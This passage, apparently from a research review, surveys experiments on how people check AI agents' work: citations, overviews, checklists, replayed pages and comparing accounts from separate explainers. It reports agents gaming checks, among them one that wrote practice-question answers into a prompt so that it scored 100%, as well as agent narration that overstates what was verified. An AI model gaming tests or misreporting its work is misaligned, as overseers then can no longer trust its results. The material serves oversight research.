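| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten, which is what a designer would want. In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

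An agent's account is a long explanation, so the most relevant comparison is between explanations with and without sources. Adding sources cut overreliance from 82.8% to 76.9%, but people still accepted more than three quarters of the wrong answers.

The best design also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the experiment, half of the answers were wrong, and people were right 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% of the time with both. If only a fifth of the answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, they would be right 65.1% of the time with sources alone and 68.5% with both. They would be right 80% of the time if they accepted every answer.

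Clicking was about as uneven as in Ding and colleagues' study. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 did so all four times they could. There was no sign that wrong answers prompted more checking than right ones. When the answer came with sources but no explanation, participants clicked in 28.2% of cases where Theta was right and 27.9% where it was wrong. When it also came with an explanation, the rates were 25.0% and 22.1%.

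Among people who saw a wrong answer with sources, those who clicked a source rejected the answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Without sources, the rate was 19.5%. People who clicked also took about twice as long to answer, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08. They chose to click, so they may have been more careful to begin with, and clicking itself may explain only part of the difference in rejection rates. Surprisingly, people who had sources but didn't click them rejected the wrong answer slightly more often than people who had none, though that difference may be due to chance.

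Even if clicking accounts for the whole difference, 63% of the people who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer. The sources were real and generally accurate, so bad links probably weren't the reason. A more likely reason is that each link opened a whole web page, where readers still had to find the relevant fact and see that it conflicted with Theta's answer. Traceable Text's links instead highlighted the matching phrase in a note already on the screen.

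Some of Theta's explanations contained a contradiction that readers could find without clicking. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it listed Brazil's population as about 213 million out of roughly 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had contradictions, and the researchers didn't assign them at random, so the questions may differ in other ways. But the 13.6-point difference compares well with the effect of adding sources, which suggests that an interface should print conflicting evidence next to the claim when it can. The parent would be more likely to notice a problem if "estimated" appeared beside the child's price in the account than if it were one click away.

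### Links as a sign of trustworthiness

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect of reference links in a preregistered experiment with 4,927 Americans, who read AI-generated search answers on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Adding links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and the increase was the same whether or not the links were valid. Invalid links can't help anyone verify an answer, so the presence of links was enough to raise trust. The links also led people to click more and spend more time on the results, but the study didn't measure whether anyone caught an error.

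Ding and colleagues likewise report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their data support this only weakly. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, a rise of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. In their regression, citations added 0.39 points, but making them random reduced that gain by 0.27, so trust was only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. Their analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all of these results look more certain than they are.

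Most of the 0.27-point difference between random and relevant citations may be chance, because a random citation looks just like a relevant one until someone hovers over it, and people hovered for only about one answer in ten. When people hovered over random citations, they trusted those answers no more than other participants trusted answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, p = .38).

Warren and colleagues also tested the effect of seeing sources without being able to open them, by showing 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Answers with source icons underneath scored no significantly higher on trust or perceived accuracy than answers with nothing underneath. Together with the small effect in Ding and colleagues' study, this suggests that links add only slightly to people's trust by looking authoritative. That look may also do little harm, because people believe wrong answers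 anyway. On a five-point scale, participants in the screenshot study rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and of wrong answers, one of which recommended watering a snake plant every day, at 3.63.

The sign effect is clearer in people's confidence. When Kim and colleagues added sources to a wrong answer that had no explanation, average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although only about 32% of people answered correctly. When the wrong answer had both sources and an explanation, average confidence was 5.61 and 23% answered correctly.

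A missing link can also be a sign, perhaps a more useful one. In Kim and colleagues' study, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer because it gave no sources. If every price in the aquarium account except the child's had a link, the parent might notice the gap. A system that always attaches the nearest matching source would remove this warning.

### When saving effort also catches errors

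Making a check easier doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *HoT* (2025) tested coloured highlights that link facts in a question to the places where the AI's answer uses them. In the study, 63 students each judged ten answers, with up to two minutes for each. The highlights cut their time by nearly 25%, but also made them more likely to believe an answer was correct, whether or not it was.

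*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways to check an AI's answer against a document: the full PDF alone, passages that a search tool retrieved from it, and an AI-written explanation. Passages and explanations both saved time, and confidence stayed high with both. But explanations made people rely more on the answers and detect fewer wrong ones. The paper calls retrieved passages a good compromise for simple checks, and suggests that people may be more accurate with the whole document for complex ones.

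An older experiment on fact-checking, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found much the same with ChatGPT's explanations. People judged claims with an explanation, with retrieved passages or with no evidence:

| Evidence shown | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

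The study was small and its results varied widely between people, so the gap between 54% and 49% means little. The drop to 35% with wrong explanations is more credible because Kim and colleagues also found that explanations increase agreement with wrong answers. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they didn't notice anything wrong.

These results are likely because a passage the AI didn't write can contradict its answer, whereas an explanation is written to support it. *HoT*'s highlights have a similar weakness. They could show the parent that the agent used "four visits" and "two adults" from the request without making the guessed price look any less reliable. A link to the agent's own narration has the same problem, since the narration only repeats the claim. Before crediting an interface with faster verification, one should ask whether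 what it shows could have proved the claim wrong.

### Could links keep accounts honest even if few people click?

Defenders of citations argue that links in an AI's account might deter false claims even if few readers click them. Newspapers print sources that few readers look up, because the possibility that someone will look makes journalists careful. None of the experiments above tests this, since the researchers fixed the answers in advance or generated them without regard to who clicked. But the experiments do provide some of the numbers needed for the argument.

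Say that each of n readers checks a false claim with probability c, and that a reader who checks it catches it with probability d. If readers act independently, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − (1 − c × d)ⁿ

Ding and colleagues' 10% and Kim and colleagues' 37% can serve as estimates of c and d, though they come from different tasks and the 37% includes people who would have rejected the answer without clicking. With these values, a single reader catches the false claim about 4% of the time. The chance that at least one reader catches it is 53% with 20 readers and 98% with 100. A false claim in a newspaper therefore has a good chance of being caught even if hardly any readers check, but the aquarium account has only one reader.

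But the same explainer writes accounts for thousands of other people, and some of them will catch its errors. That can deter errors only if the discoveries reach whoever trains the explainer and carry some penalty. Ding and colleagues looked for a penalty by measuring people's trust before and after they checked a citation. People who checked a random citation trusted the chatbot's later answers no less than before. They had seen only a web address, so many may not have realised that anything was wrong. The weak point is getting people from the link to the discovery, since they do lose trust over errors they know about. When Warren and colleagues told participants that an answer was wrong, trust fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale among those who had seen a confidence indicator.

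Training could even have the opposite effect. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers. If raters trust an answer with broken links as much as one with working links, as Li and Aral's participants did, training rewards the model for including links whether or not they work. Public chat platforms already show their sources to millions of users, yet Ouyang and Narechania found notable differences in quality among 1,517 references from nine of them, and some references led nowhere. Clickable links alone therefore don't guarantee good references, though these might have been worse without any readers to check them.

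The argument is much stronger if software does the checking. A program can open every link in every account, which raises c to 100% whatever readers do, and a developer can use the results in training. Even having people audit a random one in twenty accounts would be more reliable than hoping that reviewers click. But such checks deter errors only in claims that carry links. An explainer under pressure to support everything it writes could look harder for evidence, or it could leave out sentences that are hard to support, such as the one in the aquarium account saying that the agent estimated the child's price.

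## Does drilling down from an overview help people find an agent's mistakes?

Links are most useful to a reader who already doubts a claim. An overview with drill-down should help sooner, because the reviewer can see the whole run at a glance and choose which part to check. For the aquarium run, the overview might be a five-line outline in which the line "estimated the youth price" opens the ticket page where the agent gave up looking. But an explainer could just as naturally summarise the same steps as "gathered ticket prices", and then the parent would have no reason to open that line.

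### What people missed with the ordinary trace

Magentic-UI already offers a form of drill-down. It lists the steps of the agent's plan, with the agent's actions under each step. A reviewer can collapse a step into a short summary, or click an icon beside an action to see its screenshot. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call this display the trace. In the first of their three studies, twelve employees of a large technology firm used it while the agent worked on three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a cooking site, and work out the aquarium saving. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser, and try again.

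Many of the finished attempts still gave wrong results: one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers. Only three of the six people whose agent had estimated the youth price noticed the estimate, and none of the three got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent had added only two items to the cart, but the log listed three and the participant believed it. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetizer section, though its heading was already on the screen.

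People could step in during the run, so these figures aren't fault detection rates. They also depend on what counts as wrong. One participant saw that a list contained five of the six recipes and considered it good enough, so by the definition used here that list had no fault. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different sum, based on the average, highest or weekend price.

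How people used the trace is more informative. Four of the twelve participants concentrated on the final answer, and another four checked only if something in the output looked unlikely or wrong. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Dissanayake and colleagues heard similar things when they interviewed 12 regular AI users before their programming experiment. One user didn't look at much of what an agent did "unless it is not working". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes software developers who treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

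People who work this way open the detail only when the overview gives them a reason. Their chance of catching a fault is therefore roughly

(chance that the overview raises a doubt) × (chance that the detail then confirms it)

Suppose an overview leads people to suspect only 40% of an agent's mistakes. If they confirm 90% of those by checking the record, they will catch 36% of all the mistakes. Better links into the record can increase only the share of suspected mistakes that people confirm.

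The problem is older than language models. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work leaves people to supervise it while depriving them of the practice they need to take over. Later studies reviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues found that people monitor reliable automation less closely, and that high levels of automation can leave them less able to understand what a system is doing. Designers of displays for people who supervise self-driving or remotely operated vehicles have also had to decide how much of a machine's plans and reasoning to show. Those supervisors can often compare the display with the road, whereas the reviewer of a finished agent run has only the record and whatever they look up themselves.

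### Flowchart, cited summary or checklist

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter overviews. Clicking on a part of any of them opened annotated screenshots.

- Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows, with a frame around actions that the agent had repeated.
- Citation was a short written summary of the answer and how the agent had reached it, with underlined phrases as links.
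- Specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, and then the assumptions behind the answer, such as that the family would bring no guests.

The researchers made these overviews by hand and followed the agent's claims even where they were false, so they ticked any requirement the agent claimed to have met. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged whether finished runs had produced the right answer. They could also say they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. The full trace was always available.

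The paper reports percentages and times. The counts and the catches per hour below are arithmetic from them.

| Design | Faulty outputs caught | Average time on a faulty output | Catches per hour spent on faulty outputs | Sound outputs judged correctly | Average time on a sound output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 427 s | 3.3 | 11 of 12 | 320 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 294 s | 6.4 | 10 of 12 | 574 s |
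| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 542 s | 4.3 | 12 of 12 | 492 s |

Specification caught the most faults but took the longest on faulty outputs, so Citation comes out ahead per hour:

0.522 × 3,600 ÷ 294 ≈ 6.4

That comparison leaves out the time reviewers spend on sound outputs, which they have to check because they don't know in advance which outputs are faulty. Citation was the slowest for sound outputs. If 20 of 100 outputs were faulty and people worked at the same rates, an hour of reviewing would catch about 0.9 faults with Specification, 0.8 with Flowchart and 0.7 with Citation, which moves Citation from first to last.

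All of these rankings are uncertain. Each design had its own three tasks, two with faulty outputs and one with a sound output, so the gap between 39% and 65% may be due more to the tasks than to the designs. The times for sound outputs come from only one task per design, and all the times include thinking aloud and typing answers.

Participants' rankings were mixed too. On average, they liked Specification best and the full trace least, but when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full trace came first because of its detail. Participants also went back to the trace eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation. Several found a list of requirements hard to follow without an account of what happened during the run.

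### The controlled comparison

The third study tested an interface that combined these ideas. It kept the full trace and added a brief cited summary, a list of requirements and a list of assumptions. Clicking a requirement or assumption scrolled the trace and the screenshots to the relevant place. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a red cross as contradicted and a yellow question mark as unknown. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the runs were faulty. Participants had about five minutes per run and could use a browser freely.

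The new interface probably didn't help people find more faults, although overall accuracy was 77.1% with it and 72.9% with the ordinary trace (g = 0.18, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94). The paper doesn't give the number of faults caught, but it can be worked out from the reported averages. Twelve people made four judgments with each interface, so the two accuracies correspond to 37 and 35 correct judgments out of 48. The results list no false rejections with the new interface, so people accepted all 24 sound runs and caught 13 faulty ones. They also caught 13 with the ordinary trace, because only that number, combined with 2 false rejections, reproduces the reported averages for confidence and time.

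| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs caught (reconstructed) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Sound runs rejected (reconstructed) | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when catching a fault (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing a fault | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a sound run | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average time on a faulty run (reconstructed) | 262 s | 232 s |
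| Average time on a sound run (reconstructed) | 204 s | 211 s |

On this arithmetic, the fault detection rate was 54% with both interfaces, and the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false rejections.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were less confident when they accepted a faulty run (3.64 on average) than when they accepted a sound one (5.05), so a manager could have found many of the missed faults by sending the hesitant acceptances to a second reviewer. With the new interface, the averages were 4.82 for faulty runs and 4.71 for sound ones, so low confidence no longer helped identify missed faults. The rise in confidence for missed faults is the largest effect in the study (g = 0.85), but it is based on 11 judgments per interface, and its confidence interval runs from about zero to 1.88.

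Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green ticks were to blame, which were easy to see but sometimes wrong. A tick meant only that the agent claimed to have met the requirement. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check. Nine of the twelve checked things like the agent's arithmetic, and some missed errors elsewhere in the run. In the aquarium task, for example, a participant could confirm that a sum was correct without noticing that it was based on a guessed price.

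The new interface saved time only on faulty runs, so the saving would almost disappear in ordinary use. If 20 of 100 runs were faulty and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would spend an average of about 215 seconds per run and catch about 1.8 faults per hour with either interface.

### Replayed pages

HANSEL, which replays the web pages behind an agent's answer, did better on time. Zhang and colleagues had 14 people at a university complete eight tasks, alternating between HANSEL and a chat-style answer with source links. Both versions showed a step-by-step log. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer themselves, so to succeed on those tasks they had to correct the agent's mistake as well as notice it.

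When people got the answer right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the ordinary version. They also rated the work as less effort with HANSEL. Screen recordings suggest this was because people using the ordinary version often followed the log and repeated the agent's searches in their own browser. People finished without leaving the interface in only 2 of 42 successful trials with the ordinary version, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL.

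On faulty answers, participants were right in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL (67.9%) and 17 of 28 without it (60.7%). On correct answers, they were right in 27 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 25 of 28 without it. Their average confidence across all tasks was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it, even though they repaired only two more faulty answers with it. Zhang and colleagues also saw some participants check only that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accept the answer without checking whether those actions were correct.

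The faults suited HANSEL because a reviewer can see them on a replayed page. Two came from wrong filtering or sorting, and two from misjudging what a page showed, such as picking a product that wasn't the cheapest. An agent that never opened the right page would be a harder test.

Even so, this result is more encouraging than the one from Magentic-UI. People worked faster, with no sign that they caught fewer faults, and they checked the agent's work against web pages it hadn't written.

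### How many judgments a fair test needs

Two extra repairs out of 28 could easily be chance. The usual formula for the number of judgments needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For HANSEL's 60.7% and 67.9%,

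n ≈ 7.85 × (0.239 + 0.218) ÷ 0.0051 ≈ 700

A reliable test would therefore need about 700 judgments of faulty runs with each interface. Each of Zhang and colleagues' participants provided two, so the study would have needed about 350 people instead of 14. This estimate assumes that judgments are independent. Comparing each person's results across interfaces could reduce the number, but it would rise if an interface helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

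Reliably detecting a larger effect, such as a rise from 54% to 74%, would take fewer than 90 judgments per interface. The controlled study of Magentic-UI had 24 per interface, enough to reliably detect a rise from 54% to nearly 90% but not one much smaller. The count was 13 of 24 with both interfaces, which is compatible with a real difference of up to about 28 points in either direction. The study therefore gives no evidence that the new interface helps people detect faults, but it doesn't rule out an effect.

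Small studies can detect changes in time and confidence much more easily than changes in accuracy. Every trial produces a time and a confidence rating, even when the agent made no mistake, and these measures may change a lot even when few judgments do. This is probably one reason papers on such interfaces so often report faster and more confident reviewers but no clear change in accuracy.

### Finding facts in a run

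Other studies report large gains in accuracy, but for a different task. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard for supervising many agents at once. It draws the agents as workers in a pixel-art office, each with separate views of its activity, time, files and terminal. Eight participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two long runs, using AgentGUI for one and an existing dashboard for the other. With AgentGUI, they averaged 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% of the questions correctly instead of 80%.

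The reported p-value for the rise in accuracy is 0.031. There are 256 ways to swap or keep the two interfaces' labels across the eight participants, and 8 of them give an average difference at least as large as the real one (8/256 ≈ 0.031). For such a small study, that is reasonable evidence of some improvement, but the size of the improvement is less certain. Zhao and colleagues note that a low score of 50% with the ordinary dashboard affected the result. If that score belonged to one participant, the other seven averaged about 84%, and the gain was probably closer to 9 points than 13. The researchers also dropped one question afterwards because it had no correct answer, and accepted a wider range of answers to two others.

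The quiz questions covered topics such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced, and they showed people where to look. People saved the most time on those two topics, and AgentGUI has a dedicated view for each. This helps someone who already has a question, but participants didn't have to accept or reject the agent's work, and a reviewer who knew how long a run took might still approve a faulty one. The study could have tested this, since one of its four runs contained a serious fault. In that run, the agent had to improve a prompt for answering medical questions, and it broke its instructions by writing the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. The prompt scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test.

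In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) draw a coding agent's run as a tree, with a branch for each helper agent and errors in red. Their 20 participants answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about a different run. Accuracy was 95% with the tree and 76% with the ordinary log, and the average time fell from 99.7 seconds with the log to 44.0 with the tree. The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error was and what had caused it. Participants who were asked where an error was already knew there was one, so they didn't have to do the hardest part of a reviewer's job, which is noticing that an error exists.

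The red marks also wouldn't single out a step where the agent guessed a ticket price, because a guess causes no error message. In an example from the paper, they pointed a user to a rate limit on web searches, a shell command that was too long and an invalid tool call, all failures that software reports by itself. The user opened the three red steps, but then turned to the agent's closing summary for the overall cause instead of following the rest of the branch.

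*DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to fault-finding. Its tool summarises a multi-agent run in three layers, from the plans down to the actions in each plan and then the individual operations in the log. Twelve developers each examined two failed runs by Magentic-One for 20 minutes, one with the layers and one with a chronological log. The developers reported an average of 3.67 failures with the layers and 2.25 with the log. Their average confidence was 4.50 out of 5 with the layers and 3.42 with the log.

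All the runs had failed and there was no verified list of their faults, so nobody knows how many of the extra findings were real. Participants agreed with each other more when they used the layers: 58% of a run's failures were reported by all three people who examined it, compared with 20% with the log. The layers may have made real faults easier to see, but DiLLS also marks actions as successful or failed, and those marks could have led everyone to the same places whether or not they were right.

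DiLLS had a clear advantage in helping people find flawed plans and skipped actions, meaning planned steps that the agents never carried out. A chronological log has no line for a skipped action, but an overview that puts the plan next to the actions shows a gap. If the aquarium agent had planned to check for resident discounts but didn't, the parent could see that from such an overview, but there would be no gap to see if the check was never in the plan.

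*InconLens* (2026) instead visualises differences between repeated runs of the same task. In the aquarium example, a child's price that changed from run to run would be a strong sign that the agent was guessing. Comparing runs wouldn't expose a mistake that the agent makes every time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family weren't Washington residents, so that assumption wouldn't appear as a difference between runs.

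Visualisation also can't improve much on a record that people already understand. *ReTrace* (2025) compared two visual overviews of an AI model's written reasoning with the raw text. Participants judged correctness accurately in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, 16 of 18 with one overview and 17 of 18 with the other. The questions were easy, so these results are weak evidence about longer or more confusing records.

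### Why a reasonable-looking process wins people over

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, the most common reason participants gave for accepting a faulty answer was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Six of the twelve gave this kind of reason, including one who wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Flowchart, which emphasized the process most, had the lowest catch rate.

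A sensible process should produce more right answers than a careless one, but looking sensible is weak evidence that a run is sound if most faulty runs look sensible too. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs are faulty, and that 95% of the sound runs and 80% of the faulty ones look sensible. A reviewer who accepts every sensible-looking run will accept 76 sound runs and 16 faulty ones. About 17% of the accepted runs are faulty, compared with 20% if the reviewer had accepted everything.

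Agents often make sensible plans and carry them out badly, and shortening the log to an outline can remove the details that reveal the mistake. For example, the outline "Open the aquarium's website, find the prices, multiply by four and subtract the cost of the passes" fits equally well whether the agent found the real youth price or guessed it.

An outline can, however, reveal that a step is missing. One participant in the second study caught a mistake by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer on a travel site had a child, as the task required. DiLLS's advantage for skipped actions fits this pattern. Overviews of the process seem better for finding steps the agent skipped than steps it did badly, provided that people know which steps the task required.

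Studies of AI reasoning outside agent work also suggest that people are more willing to agree with an AI when they can see its reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a crucial piece of information and were told that the AI lacked it. Agreement with the AI still rose from 77.3% without reasoning to 81.3% with a brief version and 81.7% with an extensive one. The similar results for the two versions suggest that adjusting the amount of detail won't prevent this increase. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when its reasoning contained errors.

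*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people accepted were wrong. It was 43.6% when they saw a summary of the AI's reasoning and 41.9% when they saw the longer reasoning trace. In the controlled study of Magentic-UI, the reconstructed counts give 33% with the ordinary trace and 31% with the new interface. The figures aren't comparable across the two experiments because the overall share of wrong answers differed. In the false-trust experiment, people did best with an explanation that gave points both for and against the answer.

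### Listing assumptions and missing information

A list of assumptions also gives the reviewer reasons to doubt the answer. Six of the twelve participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study praised the assumptions in Specification, and two used them to find errors. The list can make an omission visible. The aquarium agent never ticked the residents' box, and an entry such as "assumes that the family don't live in Washington" would let the parent catch this in a second without opening the record, because they know where they live.

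Information that the agent looked for and didn't find should have its own entry for similar reasons. A parent who sees only a total can't tell whether the agent found no youth price or found that children under six enter free. One participant ranked Specification first partly because it showed what the agent couldn't find. This participant thought the other designs conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

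The third study's interface had both features, but people apparently still caught only 13 of 24 faults. One explanation is that a checklist can look reasonable too. One participant explained a decision by saying that the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. Another explanation is that the experiment limited how useful the assumptions could be, because participants were checking someone else's tasks, taken from a benchmark with one accepted answer per task. Six participants thought assumptions would be more useful in daily life. Someone planning a real family outing would know far better which assumptions were wrong.

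An agent makes many small choices, and listing all of them would recreate the problem of the long log. But when the list was short or empty, two participants worried that it was incomplete. A participant in the earlier study suggested putting the most important assumptions first, which would help if the explainer could judge their importance.

The researchers wrote the lists by hand, so the study didn't test whether an AI explainer could produce them from the record. The agent's notes may never mention the assumption that matters, for example if the agent ignored resident prices because it didn't know about them.

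## Can accounts from separate assistants expose what one of them left out?

If the explainer doesn't treat the guess at the child's price as important, it won't list it among its assumptions, and the parent will see nothing odd about the total. A second explainer might mention the guess. In the parallel design, two or more explainers read the same record without seeing each other's work. Software then matches their claims, and the interface shows where the accounts agree, where they contradict each other and what only one of them mentions.

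### Matching the claims

The software first splits each account into small claims, much as Traceable Text does with medical summaries. A language model then looks for a counterpart to each claim in the other account and decides whether the two are compatible. For the aquarium, part of the result might be:

| Account A | Account B | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The family will go four times. | The calculation covers four visits. | Agreement |
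| The two-year-old gets in free. | The two-year-old needs a ticket. | Contradiction |
| (nothing) | The agent didn't check for resident prices. | Only in B |
| The child's ticket costs $20. | The agent estimated the child's ticket at $20. | ? |

The claims about the child's price are the hardest to match. Both give $20, so software that compares figures would report agreement and not show the word "estimated", which is the only sign of the fault. *LLM Comparator* (2024), a tool for viewing two models' responses side by side, highlights the words they share. That would help here, because "estimated" would be one of the few unhighlighted words, but not when two accounts describe the same step in different words.

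A matcher can also be too strict. If it treats "under-fours get in free" and "no charge for the toddler" as separate points, the parent has to read both and realize they mean the same thing. This wastes time, but a loose matcher hides faults, so a strict one is safer until the list of differences gets too long to read.

Each claim still needs its link to the record, or a contradiction leaves the parent with one AI's word against another's.

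### How often both accounts omit the same fault

Suppose that each account omits a given fault with probability q = 0.3. If the two explainers' omissions are independent, both accounts omit the fault 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But a fault that is hard for one explainer to see is probably hard for the other too. If their omissions have a correlation of ρ,

P(both omit the fault) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

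With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%. The other outcomes follow from it:

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accounts mention the fault | 49% | 59.5% | 70% |
| Only one mentions it | 42% | 21% | 0% |
| Neither mentions it | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |

A fault appears as a difference only when exactly one account mentions it. An interface that showed the parent only the differences would therefore reveal at most 42% of faults, and 21% with a correlation of 0.5, whereas a single ordinary account mentions 70%. The interface also has to show the faults that both accounts mention, or the parent will see fewer faults than one account would have shown.

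Adding more accounts helps less than one might expect. One simple way to get a correlation of 0.5 is to suppose that the explainers behave identically for half of all faults and independently for the other half. The chance that all n accounts omit a fault is then

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3ⁿ

which is 19.5% with two accounts, 16.4% with three and 15.1% with five. It never falls below 15%, however many explainers read the record. Finding a second explainer that makes different omissions is worth more than adding a third, fourth and fifth that make the same ones.

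### Do different models omit different things?

No one seems to have measured how strongly omissions correlate across AI accounts of the same record. The closest evidence comes from test questions, and it suggests that separate assistants may leave out the same things. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one.

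Using models from different companies may not be enough to expose omissions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between the two. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so a designer who pairs the two best models available may be choosing two that miss the same things.

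A developer can test in advance how often two explainers omit the same faults. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one is wrong. The equivalent for accounts is the share of faults that both explainers omit, among those that at least one omits. In the example above, this share is 0.09 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 18% if omissions are independent and 0.195 ÷ 0.405 ≈ 48% if their correlation is 0.5. Measuring it requires records with known faults, but it doesn't require human reviewers.

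Running one explainer twice takes fewer resources than using two models, but reveals only the omissions that vary between runs. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested whether disagreement between a model's repeated answers could identify the wrong ones. It reports the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.96 for errors that changed from run to run, and between 0.34 and 0.55 for errors that repeated. The paper acknowledges that this gap is partly a result of its method, which sorted the errors by something very close to disagreement.

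Explainers can also make the same mistakes because they all read the agent's own narration, a shared source of error that models answering test questions don't have. If the agent wrote "all prices confirmed", each explainer may repeat it. A designer could withhold the narration from one explainer and give it only the pages and tool results. That explainer would find a child's price in the sum but on none of the pages. It would be worse at explaining why the agent acted as it did, but the other explainer could do that.

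Other ways of dividing the record are less useful. If one explainer reads the first half of the run and another reads the second half, a claim that only one of them makes shows only that the other never saw that part. Giving the explainers different prompts avoids this problem because both still read the whole record. One could summarise the run while the other gives the source of every figure.

The assistants can also serve different interests. One might come from the company that sells the agent and another from a firm that gains nothing if the reviewer is satisfied. This should help against an account that deliberately flatters the agent, but not against faults that both assistants miss. If the assistants then respond to each other, the design becomes a debate.

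### Full accounts or only the differences?

Two products already offer something similar. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes Council, a mode of the company's research agent, Researcher. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report on the user's question. A third model then writes a cover letter listing where the reports agree, where they diverge and what each adds. Both full reports stay available, according to Microsoft's instructions for users. Model Council, from the AI search company Perplexity, instead merges the answers. According to the technology news site CIOL, Model Council puts a question to three models, and another model resolves their conflicts where it can and writes a single answer that marks the remaining disagreements.

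In both products each model does its own research, so the user compares separate runs as well as separate accounts. If one agent never looks up the price for Washington residents, no account of its record can supply that price, but another run might find it. But when a point is missing from one report, the user can't tell whether that model never found it or found it and left it out. Microsoft's post reports benchmark gains only for Critique, a separate feature in which a second model revises the first one's draft, so those gains aren't evidence for Council.

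Merging accounts is risky when the aim is to find faults. If one account has "$20" and the other has "estimated at $20", a model that resolves conflicts could reasonably write "$20", which omits that the figure is an estimate. Summarising the majority view can also hide faults. When *LLM Comparator* has six ratings of two responses and four favour the first, it summarises the reasons behind those four. That makes sense for choosing between models, but a majority summary would leave out a fault that only one explainer mentioned.

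There is some evidence that people can cope with full texts that disagree. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) found in *One vs. Many* that readers of inconsistent AI-written passages thought less of the AI but understood the information better, and that the benefit was greatest with two passages. But two full accounts take longer to read than one, and a reviewer could spend that extra time reading the record itself.

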